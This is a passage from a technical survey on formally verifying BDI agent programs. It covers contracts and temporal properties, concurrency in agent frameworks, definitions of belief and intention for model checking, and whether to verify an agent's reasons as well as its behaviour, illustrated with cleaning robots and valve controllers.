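As well as `⟨p⟩ post`, KeY has a weaker formula, `[p] post`, which is true if `p` never terminates, or if it terminates without an exception and `post` holds afterwards. If `p` is an agent's endless loop, it never terminates, so `⟨p⟩ post` is false and `[p] post` is true whatever the postcondition is. A contract for the whole agent is therefore either impossible to satisfy or satisfied by any endless loop.

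Requirements on the whole agent need temporal operators, as in `□ ¬collision` or `□(low_battery → ◇ docked)`. Contracts are still useful inside the loop. For example, `circleMovementStep` terminates, so it can have an ordinary postcondition. If the agent starts in a safe state and each pass through the loop preserves safety, it is safe at the start of every cycle, though the verifier must still consider what happens during a cycle. Proving that the drone eventually docks requires a different argument, because a loop can preserve safety forever without making progress.

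### How many orders the agents can act in

Separate threads of control also increase the number of possible orders of events. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2024), in *On the External Concurrency of Current BDI Frameworks for MAS*, consider two sequences of three steps, a-b-c and x-y-z. If each sequence runs on its own operating-system thread, the steps can interleave in 20 ways that keep each sequence in order. If both run on an event loop, where a single thread takes tasks from a queue, and each step joins the queue only after the previous step in its sequence has finished, only two orders are possible: a-x-b-y-c-z and x-a-y-b-z-c.

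Agents don't always have their own operating-system threads. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues examined seven BDI frameworks and found that they assign threads in several ways. Jason gives each agent a thread by default, while JaKtA by default runs all agents on one thread to make runs reproducible. SPADE-BDI uses an event loop, and Astra can run successive cycles of the same agent on different threads. Wooldridge and Ciancarini's "thread of control" is therefore better understood as a logical thread, and the same agent program can have more possible runs on one platform than on another.

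The timing of agents' reasoning cycles can determine whether the program works. In an experiment in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, sixteen simulated drones had to keep a circular formation around a moving leader. When every agent completed one full cycle per simulated second, the drones kept the formation with very little error. The simulator then treated sensing, deliberating and acting as separate events, with delays between them, so that one drone could act while another was still deciding. With the same agent code and the same average rate of one cycle per second, the drones failed to keep the formation. Running the agents at two cycles per second largely fixed the problem, provided that their timing didn't vary too much. The team had deliberately written simple plans that depended on close synchronisation, and it didn't fly real drones. But when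 it ran the same code on a desktop computer with one thread per agent, the error again failed to stabilise.

A model checker can miss problems caused by overlapping reasoning cycles if its model treats each cycle as one indivisible step. A successful check then covers only systems in which cycles don't overlap. Dividing each cycle into smaller steps makes the result apply to more systems, but the checker then has to explore more possible orderings of those steps.

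The table below sets out how each difference affects verification.

| Difference | With an ordinary object | With an agent | What the verifier must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested actions | The method runs when other code calls it. | The agent may refuse or delay. | Stop relying on the postcondition; specify when the agent must accept and check that it always replies. |
| Assumptions | The precondition holds at the start, and nothing else interferes. | The guard may become false while the plan is running. | Check the rest of the plan against changes in the environment. |
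| Termination | The method finishes. | The agent runs indefinitely. | Use temporal properties for the agent and keep contracts for its individual actions. |
| Order of events | The caller waits for the method to finish. | Agents act at the same time. | Check every order that the platform allows. |

### Objects that share these features

The table's column on ordinary objects describes sequential programs, but object-oriented programs are often concurrent. Nienaltowski points out that the standard contract rule fails for concurrent programs too, because one part of a program may establish a precondition on a shared object and another part may make it false before the call runs.

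SCOOP, a system for concurrent programming in the language Eiffel, treats some preconditions as conditions to wait for. *Design by Contract in SCOOP* explains that a false precondition is an error if the calling code has already locked the object concerned; otherwise, the call waits until the precondition becomes true. An object can therefore delay a request until conditions are right, which makes it seem rather like an agent.

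Active objects resemble agents even more closely. As *Crowbar* (2021) describes them, active objects don't wait when they call one another. The caller immediately receives a future, a placeholder for a result that will arrive later. Each object runs only one process at a time, and no other process can take over until that one gives up control.

Contracts still work for active objects, but concurrency makes them more complicated. *The Right Kind of Non-Determinism* (2022) describes a precondition split into two parts. The caller must guarantee the part about the values it passes to the method, and the process that last ran inside the receiving object must guarantee the part about the object's own data, which the caller doesn't control. *Modular Analysis of Distributed Hybrid Systems using Post-Regions (Full Version)* (2023) adds that a method must restore the object's invariant whenever it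 pauses or finishes, because another process may run during a pause. The verifier also has to rule out deadlocks caused by futures.

Wooldridge and Ciancarini accept that active objects are essentially agents, except that they need not be capable of flexible autonomous behaviour. Braubach and Pokahr make a sharper distinction, arguing that requests from outside completely control an active object. This is too strong, because *Crowbar* includes an active object with a method that sends a request to the same object, and an object can use such a method to keep running without further requests from outside. A better distinction is that active objects have no built-in way to represent a goal and choose among several plans for achieving it, so a programmer who wants this has to write it.

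### Agents built out of objects

Agent systems are often written in object-oriented languages. Jason's interpreter is a Java program, and a JaKtA agent program is an ordinary Kotlin application that any Kotlin editor can open. Every belief in such a system is stored in some object, and every step of the reasoning cycle is a series of method calls. In principle, a tool for checking Java could therefore check the agent, but it would have to go through all the interpreter's internal steps, which would take a lot of computation.

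James Odell's ADTmag article for working programmers, *Objects and Agents*, describes agents as objects that can say "No" as well as "Go", meaning that they can refuse requests and start activities themselves. In one of his examples, paint booths in a General Motors factory bid for the vehicles coming down the line. A booth already using the right colour bids more, and if one booth breaks down, others take over its work without anyone recalculating a central plan.

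Odell conceded that objects can do all this. An object can decline to process a message, and Java already had ways for objects to respond to events. He saw the difference as partly one of convention, since programmers usually treat a refusal by an object as an error but a refusal by an agent as normal. He compared building agents from objects to writing object-oriented code in C, which has no objects. Both are possible, but a language designed for the purpose gives programmers a better way to think about the system. He called agents "an evolution rather than a revolution", but *Objects and Agents Compared* (Odell 2002) still treats objects and agents as distinct notions, each with its own place in software development.

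The convention does affect verification. Under the `normal_behavior` contract for `swap`, refusing by throwing an exception would count as a failure. But JML also lets a programmer specify when a method should throw an exception, so a contract can allow refusals under stated conditions. The verifier then has to work out those conditions, as it does for an agent.

Braubach and Pokahr went further and gave agents ordinary Java methods for other agents to call. Their starting point was a simple `calculateArea` method for the fractal agent, which ran immediately on the caller's thread. This took away the agent's choice and also let two threads change its data at once. They fixed these problems in three steps:

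- The method copies the data passed in and out, so that caller and agent never share it.
- The method first asks whether the agent accepts the call, and throws an exception if it doesn't.
- The method puts the work in a queue for the agent's own thread and immediately returns a future.

The combined version preserves the agent's independence, but it needs a lot of extra code, and a programmer could easily forget to protect one of the methods. Braubach and Pokahr therefore built the protection into Jadex, a Java platform for agents. When a call arrives, Jadex can give the agent the goal of deciding whether to accept it, and one of the agent's plans makes the decision. To the caller, this looks like an ordinary method call, except that the result comes in a future.

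The syntax of a call doesn't show whether the receiver is an agent. A contract for the Jadex version of `calculateArea` could guarantee that the method returns a future, but the agent's beliefs and plans determine whether that future will ever contain part of an image.

### How much of the difference is in the code

Objects can also delay or refuse requests, run on their own threads and continue forever. A Java web server, for example, never finishes, and proving that it eventually answers every request involves the same kind of temporal property as proving that a robot eventually returns to its dock. Most of the difficulties in the table above are therefore common to concurrent, long-running software in general, but agent programs routinely have all of them at once.

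Agent programs differ from object-oriented programs in that their language gives beliefs, goals and intentions fixed roles. For example, a cleaning robot might be required never to start vacuuming a room it believes is clean. If the robot's program is object-oriented and has an array called `dirty`, a programmer could put the assertion `dirty[room]` at the start of the `vacuum` method. This is a good check as long as the array records what the robot believes, which somebody has to establish for each program and again when another programmer changes the code. Finding the robot's intentions would be harder, as they might be spread over several variables and a half-finished series of method calls.

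The AgentSpeak interpreter handles the belief base the same way in every program, updating it from percepts and consulting it to evaluate guards. A tool can therefore use one definition of belief for the whole language. The difference from object-oriented programs is mainly one of description, but the description is useful because the interpreter makes it accurate, which renaming a Java class `Belief` would not do.

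Even BDI languages don't always record the purpose of an agent's actions, which a verifier would like to know. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues discuss a plan for making tea that starts when the agent becomes thirsty. Since a change in the agent's beliefs triggers the plan, the resulting intention has no goal attached to it, and the purpose of making tea exists only in the designer's mind. A tool could trace the tea-making to the event that triggered it, but not to a goal. Their extended languages require every plan to belong to an explicit goal, so that the agent's state includes the purpose too.

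Shoham thought that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer", but he also set conditions for calling a component a belief. A checker needs a definition of belief at least that strict to test what an agent believes.

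## Defining beliefs and intentions so that a program can be checked for them

To verify that a cleaning robot never starts vacuuming a room it believes is clean, a checker has to determine what the robot believes in each state of the program. The first logics for BDI agents define belief precisely, but in terms of possible worlds, which an ordinary program doesn't specify.

Wooldridge and Ciancarini give an example of a requirement in such a logic, intended as part of the specification of a process control system. If agent i believes that valve 32 is open, i should intend that agent j believe it too:

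```
(Bel i Open(valve32)) → (Intend i (Bel j Open(valve32)))
```

The formula lets the programmer choose how i informs j, which is good in a specification. But nobody can check a program against the formula without knowing what `Bel` and `Intend` mean for that program.

### Belief as truth in every possible world

A possible world is one way things could be, given the information the agent has. Suppose the robot has seen dirt in room 1 and hasn't yet looked into room 2. Two worlds are then possible, one in which both rooms are dirty and one in which only room 1 is. Room 1 is dirty in both, so the robot believes that room 1 is dirty. Room 2 is dirty in one world and clean in the other, so the robot believes neither that room 2 is dirty nor that it is clean.

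Bourahla and Benmohamed (2005), in *Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems*, state the definition formally. Without the details about time, it is:

```
w ⊨ Bel(i, φ)   iff   v ⊨ φ for every world v that is belief-accessible to i from w
```

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the world on its left, and "iff" means "if and only if". The belief-accessible worlds are those consistent with the agent's information. The definitions of desire and intention have the same form, but each uses its own set of accessible worlds. In the full version, each world is a tree with a single past and many possible futures, and the accessible worlds can differ from one moment to the next, so the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions can change over time.

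Logicians understand the mathematics of possible worlds well. Rao and Georgeff's 1993 algorithm checks a formula against a BDI model in time polynomial in the size of its input, but that input must include the worlds and the accessibility relations, which specify which worlds are accessible from each world.

For a purely temporal property, a tool can build the model by running the program and recording its states and the steps between them. Wooldridge and Ciancarini ask how anyone would do the same for beliefs, starting from a program in a language such as Pascal. The program's variables and instructions don't determine which worlds are belief-accessible. For the same reason, programmers can't tell from the valve formula what data their program should store.

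In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, Wooldridge (2000) called a theory of agents "computationally grounded" if it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete computational model. He argued that only such a theory can be said to express properties of real multi-agent systems.

### Getting the worlds from a program

One way to ground the theory is to use the system's own states as the worlds. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every global state (state of the whole system) in which the agent's local state is the same as it is now. If the robot's memory would be identical whether room 2 was clean or dirty, the robot doesn't know which it is. These models are called interpreted systems, and distributed computing researchers used them successfully to reason about networks of processors.

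This definition suits knowledge better than belief. The actual state is always one of the states that the agent can't tell apart, so whatever the agent "knows" is true. A definition of belief must allow for false beliefs, such as those of a robot with a faulty sensor.

Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, object that the definition also credits agents with knowledge they don't have. Suppose the robot's memory has its present contents in only one global state, and the only possible next event in that state is a lift door closing on another floor. By the definition, the robot knows that the door is about to close, even if it has no data about lifts. They also consider the method needlessly roundabout, because it examines many global states to determine something that depends only on the agent's own state.

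Bourahla and Benmohamed tried to generate the possible worlds from a program written in their own small language, which lets programmers test statements about belief and set them to true. In their example, one agent reads news and sends an item to another only if it doesn't believe the other already has it. When an acknowledgement arrives, the program sets a belief about the receiver to true. A tool builds each agent's state space and works out which of the receiver's states are compatible with the sender's beliefs. The resulting model has possible worlds, but the tool derives them from belief statements already in the program. A checker could verify a simple property by reading those statements directly.

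### Beliefs as stored data

BDI languages make this possible because their interpreters store beliefs explicitly and change them by fixed rules. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (2008), Bordini and colleagues give the rule for adding a belief:

```
⟨BB, +b : I, S⟩  →  ⟨BB ∪ {b}, I, S′⟩
```

The left side describes the agent before the step. `BB` is its belief base, and `S` is the current stage of its reasoning cycle. Its stack of things to do is `+b : I`, where `+b`, the top instruction, adds belief `b`, and `I` is the rest of the stack. On the right, after the step, `b` is in the belief base, `+b` is gone from the stack, and the stage is now `S′`.

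Suppose the robot's belief base is `{dirty(room1)}` and its stack contains `+at(room1)` followed by `!vacuum(room1)`. After the step, the belief base is `{dirty(room1), at(room1)}`, and only `!vacuum(room1)` is left on the stack.

The rule doesn't compare the new belief with the old ones. If a robot believes `empty` (its arm is holding nothing) and adds `busy`, it will have both beliefs until something deletes one of them. Bordini and colleagues therefore include the deletion in a plan for picking up a block, which in slightly different notation is:

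```
+!pickup(block1) : block(block1) & empty <- pickup(block1); -empty; +busy.
```

Other rules cover deleting beliefs, adopting goals, choosing plans and handling messages. A language's rules together are called its operational semantics. They define the agent's state after every step, so a checker can read the agent's beliefs from its belief base.

Goals are slightly harder to find. Dennis and colleagues built a toolkit of Java classes for writing interpreters for BDI languages. Agents built with it don't keep a separate list of goals. Each intention is a stack of rows, and each row pairs a step with the event that put it there. The toolkit finds goals by searching these rows for events in which the agent committed to one.

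### The property language

Bordini and colleagues used these data structures to define a language for writing requirements. It has five basic kinds of formula, in which `ag` is the name of an agent:

| Formula | Reading | True in a state if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| `B(ag, f)` | `ag` believes `f` | `f` is in `ag`'s belief base |
| `G(ag, f)` | `ag` has the goal `f` | `ag`'s intentions contain an event committing it to achieve `f` |
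| `I(ag, f)` | `ag` intends `f` | `G(ag, f)` is true and `ag` has chosen a means of achieving `f` |
| `A(ag, f)` | `ag` did `f` | the last action that changed the environment was `f`, and `ag` took it |
| `P(f)` | `f` is perceptible | `f` is a percept that is true in the environment |

Users can combine these formulas with "and", "or", "not" and the temporal operators.

The `f` in each formula must be a single statement without variables. `B(robot, dirty(room1))` is allowed, but `B(robot, dirty(Room))` isn't, because `Room` is a variable. To express that the robot believes some room is dirty, the user has to write a formula for each room and join them with "or".

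Negation can go outside `B` but not inside it. `¬B(robot, dirty(room1))` means only that `dirty(room1)` is missing from the belief base, which is also true if the robot has never heard of room 1. If the requirement is that the robot believes the room isn't dirty, the program needs a separate belief, such as `clean(room1)`.

`G` and `I` apply only to achievement goals, which are states of affairs the agent wants to bring about. Some BDI languages also have perform goals, which are sequences of steps that need not lead to any particular belief. `G` does not hold for a robot whose only goal is a perform goal, such as driving around a building.

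The table below shows how `G` and `I` change as the cleaning robot receives the goal `clean` and starts its plan to go to room 1 and vacuum it.

| What has just happened | `G(robot, clean)` | `I(robot, clean)` | `G(robot, goto(room1))` | `I(robot, goto(room1))` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal to clean arrives | true | false | false | false |
| The robot chooses its cleaning plan | true | true | false | false |
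| The robot takes the plan's first step, committing to `goto(room1)` | true | true | true | false |
| The robot chooses a plan for getting there | true | true | true | true |

In the second row, going to room 1 is already on the robot's stack, but only as a planned step that the robot hasn't committed to as a goal. For the same reason, `I(robot, vacuum(room1))` is false while the robot travels to room 1. In everyday English, the robot intends to vacuum the room during that trip, so a user who relied on the ordinary meaning of "intends" could write a requirement that a correct program fails.

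Dennis and colleagues later changed the definition of `B`. In the 2011 version of the property language, `B(ag, f)` is true if `f` is a logical consequence of the agent's state, as the agent's programming language implements consequence. This matters for agents that reason with rules. Suppose the robot has this rule, in which `:-` means "if":

```
needs_cleaning(Room) :- dirty(Room), unoccupied(Room).
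```

If the belief base contains `dirty(room1)` and `unoccupied(room1)` but not `needs_cleaning(room1)`, then `B(robot, needs_cleaning(room1))` is false by the 2008 definition. It is true by the 2011 definition if the language applies such rules when it answers queries. The 2011 definition is better for these agents, because a plan with the guard `needs_cleaning(room1)` would apply here, and the checker should evaluate the guard as the agent does.

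The change also means that `B` can be defined differently for two agents in the same system if they are written in different languages. Anyone comparing what those agents believe has to know how each language evaluates a query.

### Why the operators can't be nested

The valve requirement requires i to intend that j believe valve 32 is open. The property language can't express a belief inside an intention because `f` must be a plain statement, so `I(i, B(j, open(valve32)))` isn't a formula.

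Bordini and colleagues left out nesting because agent programming languages typically don't implement a full logic of belief. Agent i's belief base is a set of statements that needn't include a model of what j believes, so a nested operator would have no data to refer to. Checking j's belief base wouldn't help, because it would show what j believes, while the formula concerns what i is trying to make j believe.

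A programmer can get around this by giving i a goal with a name such as `informed(j, valve32)`. The requirement then becomes:

```
□( B(i, open(valve32)) → I(i, informed(j, valve32)) )
```

The checker treats `informed(j, valve32)` as a name with no internal structure and doesn't connect it to j's beliefs. If i's program adds `informed(j, valve32)` to i's belief base as soon as it sends a message, i will believe it has succeeded even if the message gets lost. The user should therefore also check the result:

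```
□( B(i, open(valve32)) → ◇ B(j, open(valve32)) )
```

Together, these requirements serve much of the original formula's purpose. They are less useful when agents need to reason about one another's beliefs. In Shoham's example from network protocols, processor B holds back its next message because it knows that processor A doesn't yet know the network is working again. The tool lets developers define a richer logic of belief for their own language, but the language has to store the data that logic needs.

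### Formulas that are true for longer or shorter than expected

`A(ag, f)` looks as though it should be true only at the moment of the action. In fact, it stays true until some agent next changes the environment. Suppose a robot may close a door only if it believes the room is empty, and somebody writes:

```
□( A(robot, close) → B(robot, empty_room) )
```

The robot believes the room is empty and closes the door. A minute later it detects a person inside and drops the belief. If no other action has changed the environment, `A(robot, close)` is still true but `B(robot, empty_room)` is now false, so the check fails even though the robot had the required belief when it acted.

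The user needs a formula about the moment at which `A(robot, close)` becomes true. With `closed` as shorthand for `A(robot, close)` and `empty` for `B(robot, empty_room)`, and with R in the same order as in `signal R docked`, one such formula is:

```
□( ¬closed → ((closed ∧ empty) R (¬closed ∨ empty)) )
```

This means that whenever `closed` is false, the robot must have the belief in the next state where `closed` is true, if there is one. After that, the belief is allowed to change. The formula still misses a second closing if no agent takes a different action in between, because `closed` stays true.

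The same feature can make a bad program pass. If the robot starts vacuuming once and no agent ever changes the environment again, `A(robot, start_vacuum)` stays true forever. The program then satisfies `□◇ A(robot, start_vacuum)`, even though that formula appears to require the robot to start vacuuming repeatedly.

To keep the number of states manageable, Bordini and colleagues check a program against its requirements only after an agent completes a full reasoning cycle. They warn users not to write properties that depend on changes within a cycle. If an agent adds a belief and deletes it before the cycle ends, `□ ¬B(ag, f)` can pass even though the agent briefly believed `f` and may have acted on it.

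The plan for picking up a block shows how much can depend on the length of a cycle. After the robot picks up the block, the plan deletes `empty` and then adds `busy`. Suppose the requirement is that the robot always believes one or the other:

```
□( B(robot, empty) ∨ B(robot, busy) )
```

If the interpreter carries out one step per cycle, one cycle ends after the robot has deleted `empty` but before it has added `busy`, so the check fails. The same plan passes the same check if the interpreter carries out the whole plan in one cycle. Dennis and colleagues let the designers of each interpreter decide where in the cycle the checker should look, so users have to find out what those designers chose.

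An agent can also perceive something before it believes it. In some languages, the interpreter responds to a new percept by creating an intention to add the belief, and the belief enters the belief base only when the agent carries out that intention. A requirement such as `□(P(obstacle) → B(robot, obstacle))` would then fail for a robot that is working normally. The requirement needs to allow for the delay with `◇ B(robot, obstacle)`, or limit the delay if a late reaction would be dangerous.

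### Is a belief base really a set of beliefs?

A sceptic could say that all this proves things about a list that somebody has decided to call "beliefs". The AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned against giving parts of programs impressive names that they hadn't earned. Shoham accepted the warning, pointing out that if the labels are arbitrary, one could just as well swap "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components "F112" and "F358". He proposed three conditions for using a mental term:

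1. There is a precise theory of the term, with a clear semantics, and it corresponds to the ordinary use of the word.
2. Somebody has shown that the component of the machine obeys the theory.
3. Somebody has shown that the theory plays a nontrivial role in analysing or designing the machine.

The property language provides a precise theory, though how well it matches the ordinary use of "belief" is debatable. Like human beliefs, entries in a belief base guide what the agent does and can be wrong. But an agent can have both `empty` and `busy` in its belief base without anything prompting it to resolve the conflict. Shoham left it to the user to judge whether the theory is close enough to common sense for the application.

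For a BDI program, showing that the component obeys the theory means showing that the interpreter follows the language's rules. Dennis and colleagues did not prove this for their interpreter for GOAL, another BDI language. They implemented a variant of the published language without proving the two equivalent, though they thought such a proof would be manageable. Their checker runs the program on that interpreter, so its results apply to the program as that interpreter executes it. If developers run the program on a different interpreter, they need some reason to think the program will behave the same way.

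The theory's role is the easiest to establish. The interpreter evaluates guards against the belief base and takes its next step from the intentions, so swapping the two would break the program.

This justifies the word "belief" better than it justifies the names programmers give to individual beliefs. A programmer could replace `dirty(room1)` with `F112` throughout the program, the environment model and the requirements, and every check would give the same result. The entry is about dirt because of the code that turns sensor readings into percepts, and the rules for belief don't cover that code. If it reports dirt whenever the lights are off, the robot will have a well-defined belief called `dirty(room1)` that tracks darkness. McDermott's warning therefore still applies to the names of individual beliefs.

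### Agents that believe every consequence of their beliefs

Under the possible-worlds definition, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, because if `p` and "if `p` then `q`" are true in every accessible world, so is `q`. The agent also believes every tautology (a statement that is true in all circumstances, such as "room 1 is dirty or it isn't"). This is called logical omniscience, a concept that goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka.

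Logical omniscience is a problem for a checker because real programs take time to compute what follows from their beliefs. Suppose the robot's beliefs include a map and the locations of twenty dirty rooms. The shortest route through them follows from these beliefs, so a logically omniscient robot would already believe that this route is the shortest. A program with no route planner would therefore satisfy a requirement that the robot eventually work out the shortest route.

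Shoham thought the idealisation was harmless for the network protocols he discussed, because what each processor knew was so simple that the effort of reasoning didn't matter. But he considered it useless for cryptographic protocols based on number theory. Many of these are secure because finding the prime factors of a huge number takes too long. An omniscient eavesdropper who knew the number would also know its factors, so every such protocol would look broken.

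Alechina and Logan avoid the problem by defining belief syntactically, so an agent believes a statement only if its state contains something that stands for that statement. Their method also works for agents that don't store an explicit list of beliefs. It treats an agent's state as memory locations and uses a fixed translation from the values in those locations to beliefs. If the location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the agent believes that the outside temperature is 20°C. The translation might also turn every value above 20 into the belief that it is warm. If the sensor fails and the location is empty, the agent may have no belief about the temperature.

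An agent whose two thermometers disagree may believe both that it is warm and that it isn't. On the syntactic account, the agent has two conflicting beliefs, and the checker can report them. The possible-worlds account can't represent this as easily, because no world is both warm and not warm. The agent would therefore have no accessible worlds, so every statement would be trivially true in all of them and the agent would believe everything. Many logics of belief rule out contradictory beliefs for this reason, although a real robot's thermometers can still disagree.

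Alechina and Logan report the objection that a syntactically defined belief operator has no interesting logical properties. For example, `B(ag, p)` and a belief that `p` implies `q` do not determine whether the agent believes `q`. They reply that this is intentional, because the properties of an agent's beliefs should come from its program and architecture.

Their example is SimpleAPL, a cut-down BDI language in which an agent never has a goal that it believes it has already achieved. So "if the agent believes `p`, it doesn't have the goal `p`" is a valid axiom for SimpleAPL, though it isn't a law of logic. Alechina and Logan used axioms of this kind to prove that a vacuum-cleaning agent would achieve its goals. The agent has two rooms to clean, and cleaning one room uses up its battery. When the battery is empty, the agent goes to room 2, if it isn't already there, and charges its battery.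 If it starts in room 1 with a full battery, it is guaranteed to finish after three rounds of its program, in which it cleans one room, charges the battery, and cleans the other.

More exactly, they proved that the agent will end up believing that both rooms are clean. The axiom for the cleaning action describes how the agent's beliefs change when it cleans, so the proof doesn't show that any dirt has been removed.

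### When it is safe to assume that an agent draws conclusions

Some agents draw conclusions from their beliefs, and a strictly syntactic definition of belief requires modeling every step of that reasoning. Alechina and Logan consider it acceptable to assume the conclusions without modeling the steps, provided that the agent's own reasoning procedure can reach them and finishes quickly compared with the timescale that matters for the requirement.

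An agent that applies a few simple rules to a fixed set of facts will usually meet both conditions. An agent whose rules include arithmetic may not, because it could go on deriving new numbers forever. The suggested solution is a time limit. If the model samples the agent's state every ten minutes, it can attribute to the agent whatever the agent could derive in that time.

The 2011 definition of `B` takes a similar shortcut by counting a statement as believed if the language's query procedure would derive it. This avoids crediting the agent with conclusions that its procedure can't derive. But the statement counts as believed even if the agent never runs the query, and the time the query would take doesn't appear in the run. The shortcut is reasonable for a robot with a few rules about dirty rooms, but it would be a mistake for one that has to stop within half a second and needs two seconds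 to conclude that somebody is in the way.

Alechina and Logan argue that verifying real agent programs inevitably involves treating belief syntactically. They point out that an earlier checker for AgentSpeak did so, even though its developers officially used a possible-worlds logic. Their argument is persuasive for BDI programs, where the belief base is available and is what the agent consults.

### Combining the two accounts

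Logicians have also looked for ways to represent both what an agent has stored and what follows from it. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* introduced several logics in which agents aren't omniscient. In one, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it, so a cleaning robot with no concept of a lift has no beliefs about lifts.

More recent work starts from the belief base. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which are in the base, from implicit beliefs, which follow from them. The possible worlds are those in which everything in the base is true, so they don't have to be specified separately. If the robot's base contains `dirty(room1)` and "if room 1 is dirty, it needs cleaning", the robot explicitly believes both statements and implicitly believes that room 1 needs cleaning.

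Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, also use an agent's belief base to compute what the agent is aware of. de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, extend the use of belief bases to motivation.

The distinction is useful because some requirements concern what an agent could work out. In the dining cryptographers problem, which researchers have modelled with interpreted systems, a group wants to find out whether one of its members paid for dinner, without revealing which one. If a member could identify the payer from the messages they have seen, the protocol has failed, even if they never make the deduction. A check based on explicit belief would miss the leak, so the check should use implicit belief or the possible-worlds definition of knowledge. For a robot that must not start vacuuming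 a room it believes is clean, the check should use the beliefs that its guards test.

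## Checking why an agent acted as well as what it did

A robot that vacuums room 1 because it believes the room is dirty can behave the same for months as one that vacuums room 1 every Tuesday. Both may satisfy every behavioural property, that is, every requirement that refers only to actions and events in the environment. A property about reasons also refers to what the agent believes, wants or intends. Such properties take extra work to write and are easy to get wrong, so they are worth writing only if they catch something that behavioural properties miss.

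### The argument for checking reasons

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, argue for checking an agent's reasons partly on practical grounds. Nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can prove that an action will have the effect the agent expects. But a team can prove that the agent never chooses an option it believes will turn out badly. Dennis and colleagues describe this as replacing the formula `□ ¬bad` (nothing bad ever happens) with `□ B ¬bad`, which concerns only what the agent believes.

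One of their examples is a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. With "always" written out, the property is:

```
□( B(can_leave) → (B(found) ∨ B(area_empty)) )
```

If the robot believes it can leave, it must also believe either that it has found somebody or that the area is empty. At each location the checker tries both a sensor reading that detects a survivor and one that doesn't. The property still holds if the robot misses a person under the rubble and leaves, because the robot made the best decision it could with the information it had.

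Fisher, Dennis and Webster also compare agents with people. We call a driver safe if they took account of what they knew and competently made the safest decision they could see. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and the analysis rarely goes further. They point out that we can inspect an agent's intentions, unlike a pilot's.

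### Three valve controllers

Suppose a controller must close the inlet valve of a tank when the pressure is high. Here are three candidates, in the notation used for the cleaning robot:

```
R:   +high : true <- !relieve.
     +!relieve : true <- close.

W:   +tick : true <- close.

T:   +tick : true <- close.
```

Controller R has a pressure sensor. When it comes to believe `high`, it adopts the goal `relieve`, and its plan for that goal closes the valve. W has no pressure sensor and closes the valve when a timer ticks. T has the same program as W but does have a pressure sensor, so `high` enters its belief base, where no plan ever uses it. (Inside a formula, R still means "release".)

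The results depend on three assumptions. A percept persists once it arrives, like an alarm light that stays on until somebody resets it. Each reasoning cycle takes one step, in which the controller updates its beliefs from all its new percepts, adopts a goal and a plan for it, or acts. Only the controller acts on the tank, so `A(close)` stays true once it has closed the valve.

There is only one agent, so the formulas can leave out its name:

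```
(1) Response:         □( P(high) → ◇ A(close) )
(2) Belief first:     B(high) R ¬A(close)
(3) Intention first:  I(relieve) R ¬A(close)
```

The response property is behavioural. It requires that whenever high pressure is perceptible, the controller closes the valve then or later. "Belief first" forbids closing the valve until after the controller has come to believe that the pressure is high. "Intention first" forbids closing it until after the controller has come to intend to relieve the pressure. (The two sides of "release" are in the same order as in `signal R docked`.)

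Now suppose that high pressure and the tick always arrive together in the environment model, perhaps because the pump that raises the pressure also triggers the timer.

| Controller | (1) Response | (2) Belief first | (3) Intention first |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Pass. Believing `high` leads it to adopt `relieve`, and its plan for `relieve` closes the valve. | Pass. It believes `high` two states before the valve closes. | Pass. It intends `relieve` one state before the valve closes. |
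| W | Pass. The tick comes with the high pressure, and W closes the valve on the tick. | Fail. It closes the valve without ever believing `high`. | Fail. It never has the goal `relieve`. |
| T | Pass, for the same reason as W. | Pass. `high` and `tick` enter its belief base together, one state before the valve closes. | Fail. It never has the goal `relieve`. |

All three do what the plant needs in this environment, and the response property doesn't distinguish them. T's pass on "belief first" is somewhat suspect, because its belief about the pressure happens to come first but plays no part in what T does.

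That pass also depends on how much an agent does in one cycle. In the version of AgentSpeak described earlier, an agent can update its beliefs and carry out a step of an intention in the same cycle. T could then start to believe `high` and close the valve in a single state, which "belief first" forbids. For such an interpreter, the user could instead write `B(high) R (¬A(close) ∨ B(high))`, which allows both in the same state.

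### When the tick and the pressure arrive separately

If the environment model is changed so that high pressure and the tick arrive independently, either may come first or never come. R still passes everything. W and T now fail the response property, with a counterexample in which the pressure rises but the tick never comes. T also fails "belief first", because the tick can arrive before the pressure rises.

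If the timer is certain to tick eventually, W and T pass the response property again, since "eventually" sets no deadline. Even a tick an hour before the pressure rises is enough, because `A(close)` stays true from then on. This too has a behavioural remedy. The formula `P(high) R ¬A(close)` forbids closing the valve until after high pressure becomes perceptible, so both W and T fail it when the tick comes first.

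This result weakens the case for checking reasons. Everything wrong with W and T shows up in their behaviour, provided that the environment model is broad enough and the behavioural requirements are complete. A sceptic could extend the argument to any two controllers. A behavioural check can find any difference in how they behave if it includes an environment where that difference appears, and it is hard to see why a safety engineer should care about a difference in reasons that never affects behaviour.

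"Intention first" can also reject good programs. Consider a controller with a pressure sensor and a single plan:

```
+high : true <- close.
```

This controller closes the valve because the pressure is high. It fails "intention first" only because its programmer didn't give it a goal called `relieve`. When high pressure and the tick arrive together, it gets exactly the same results as T, even though only T is faulty.

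### Why behaviour may not be enough

The sceptic's check works only if the model includes the run in which the pressure rises without a tick. An engineer who has only ever seen the pump cause both might leave that run out. The response property then holds for all three controllers, and the engineer gets no sign that a run is missing. "Belief first" still exposes W, and "intention first" exposes both W and T. A property about reasons can therefore expose a faulty controller even when the model omits the run that a behavioural property would need to expose it.

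This advantage is real but limited. Dennis and colleagues already use a broad model, in which the checker tries every combination of percepts the agent might receive. In such a model, checking the behavioural properties alone exposes W and T, so checking reasons mainly guards against mistakes in the model.

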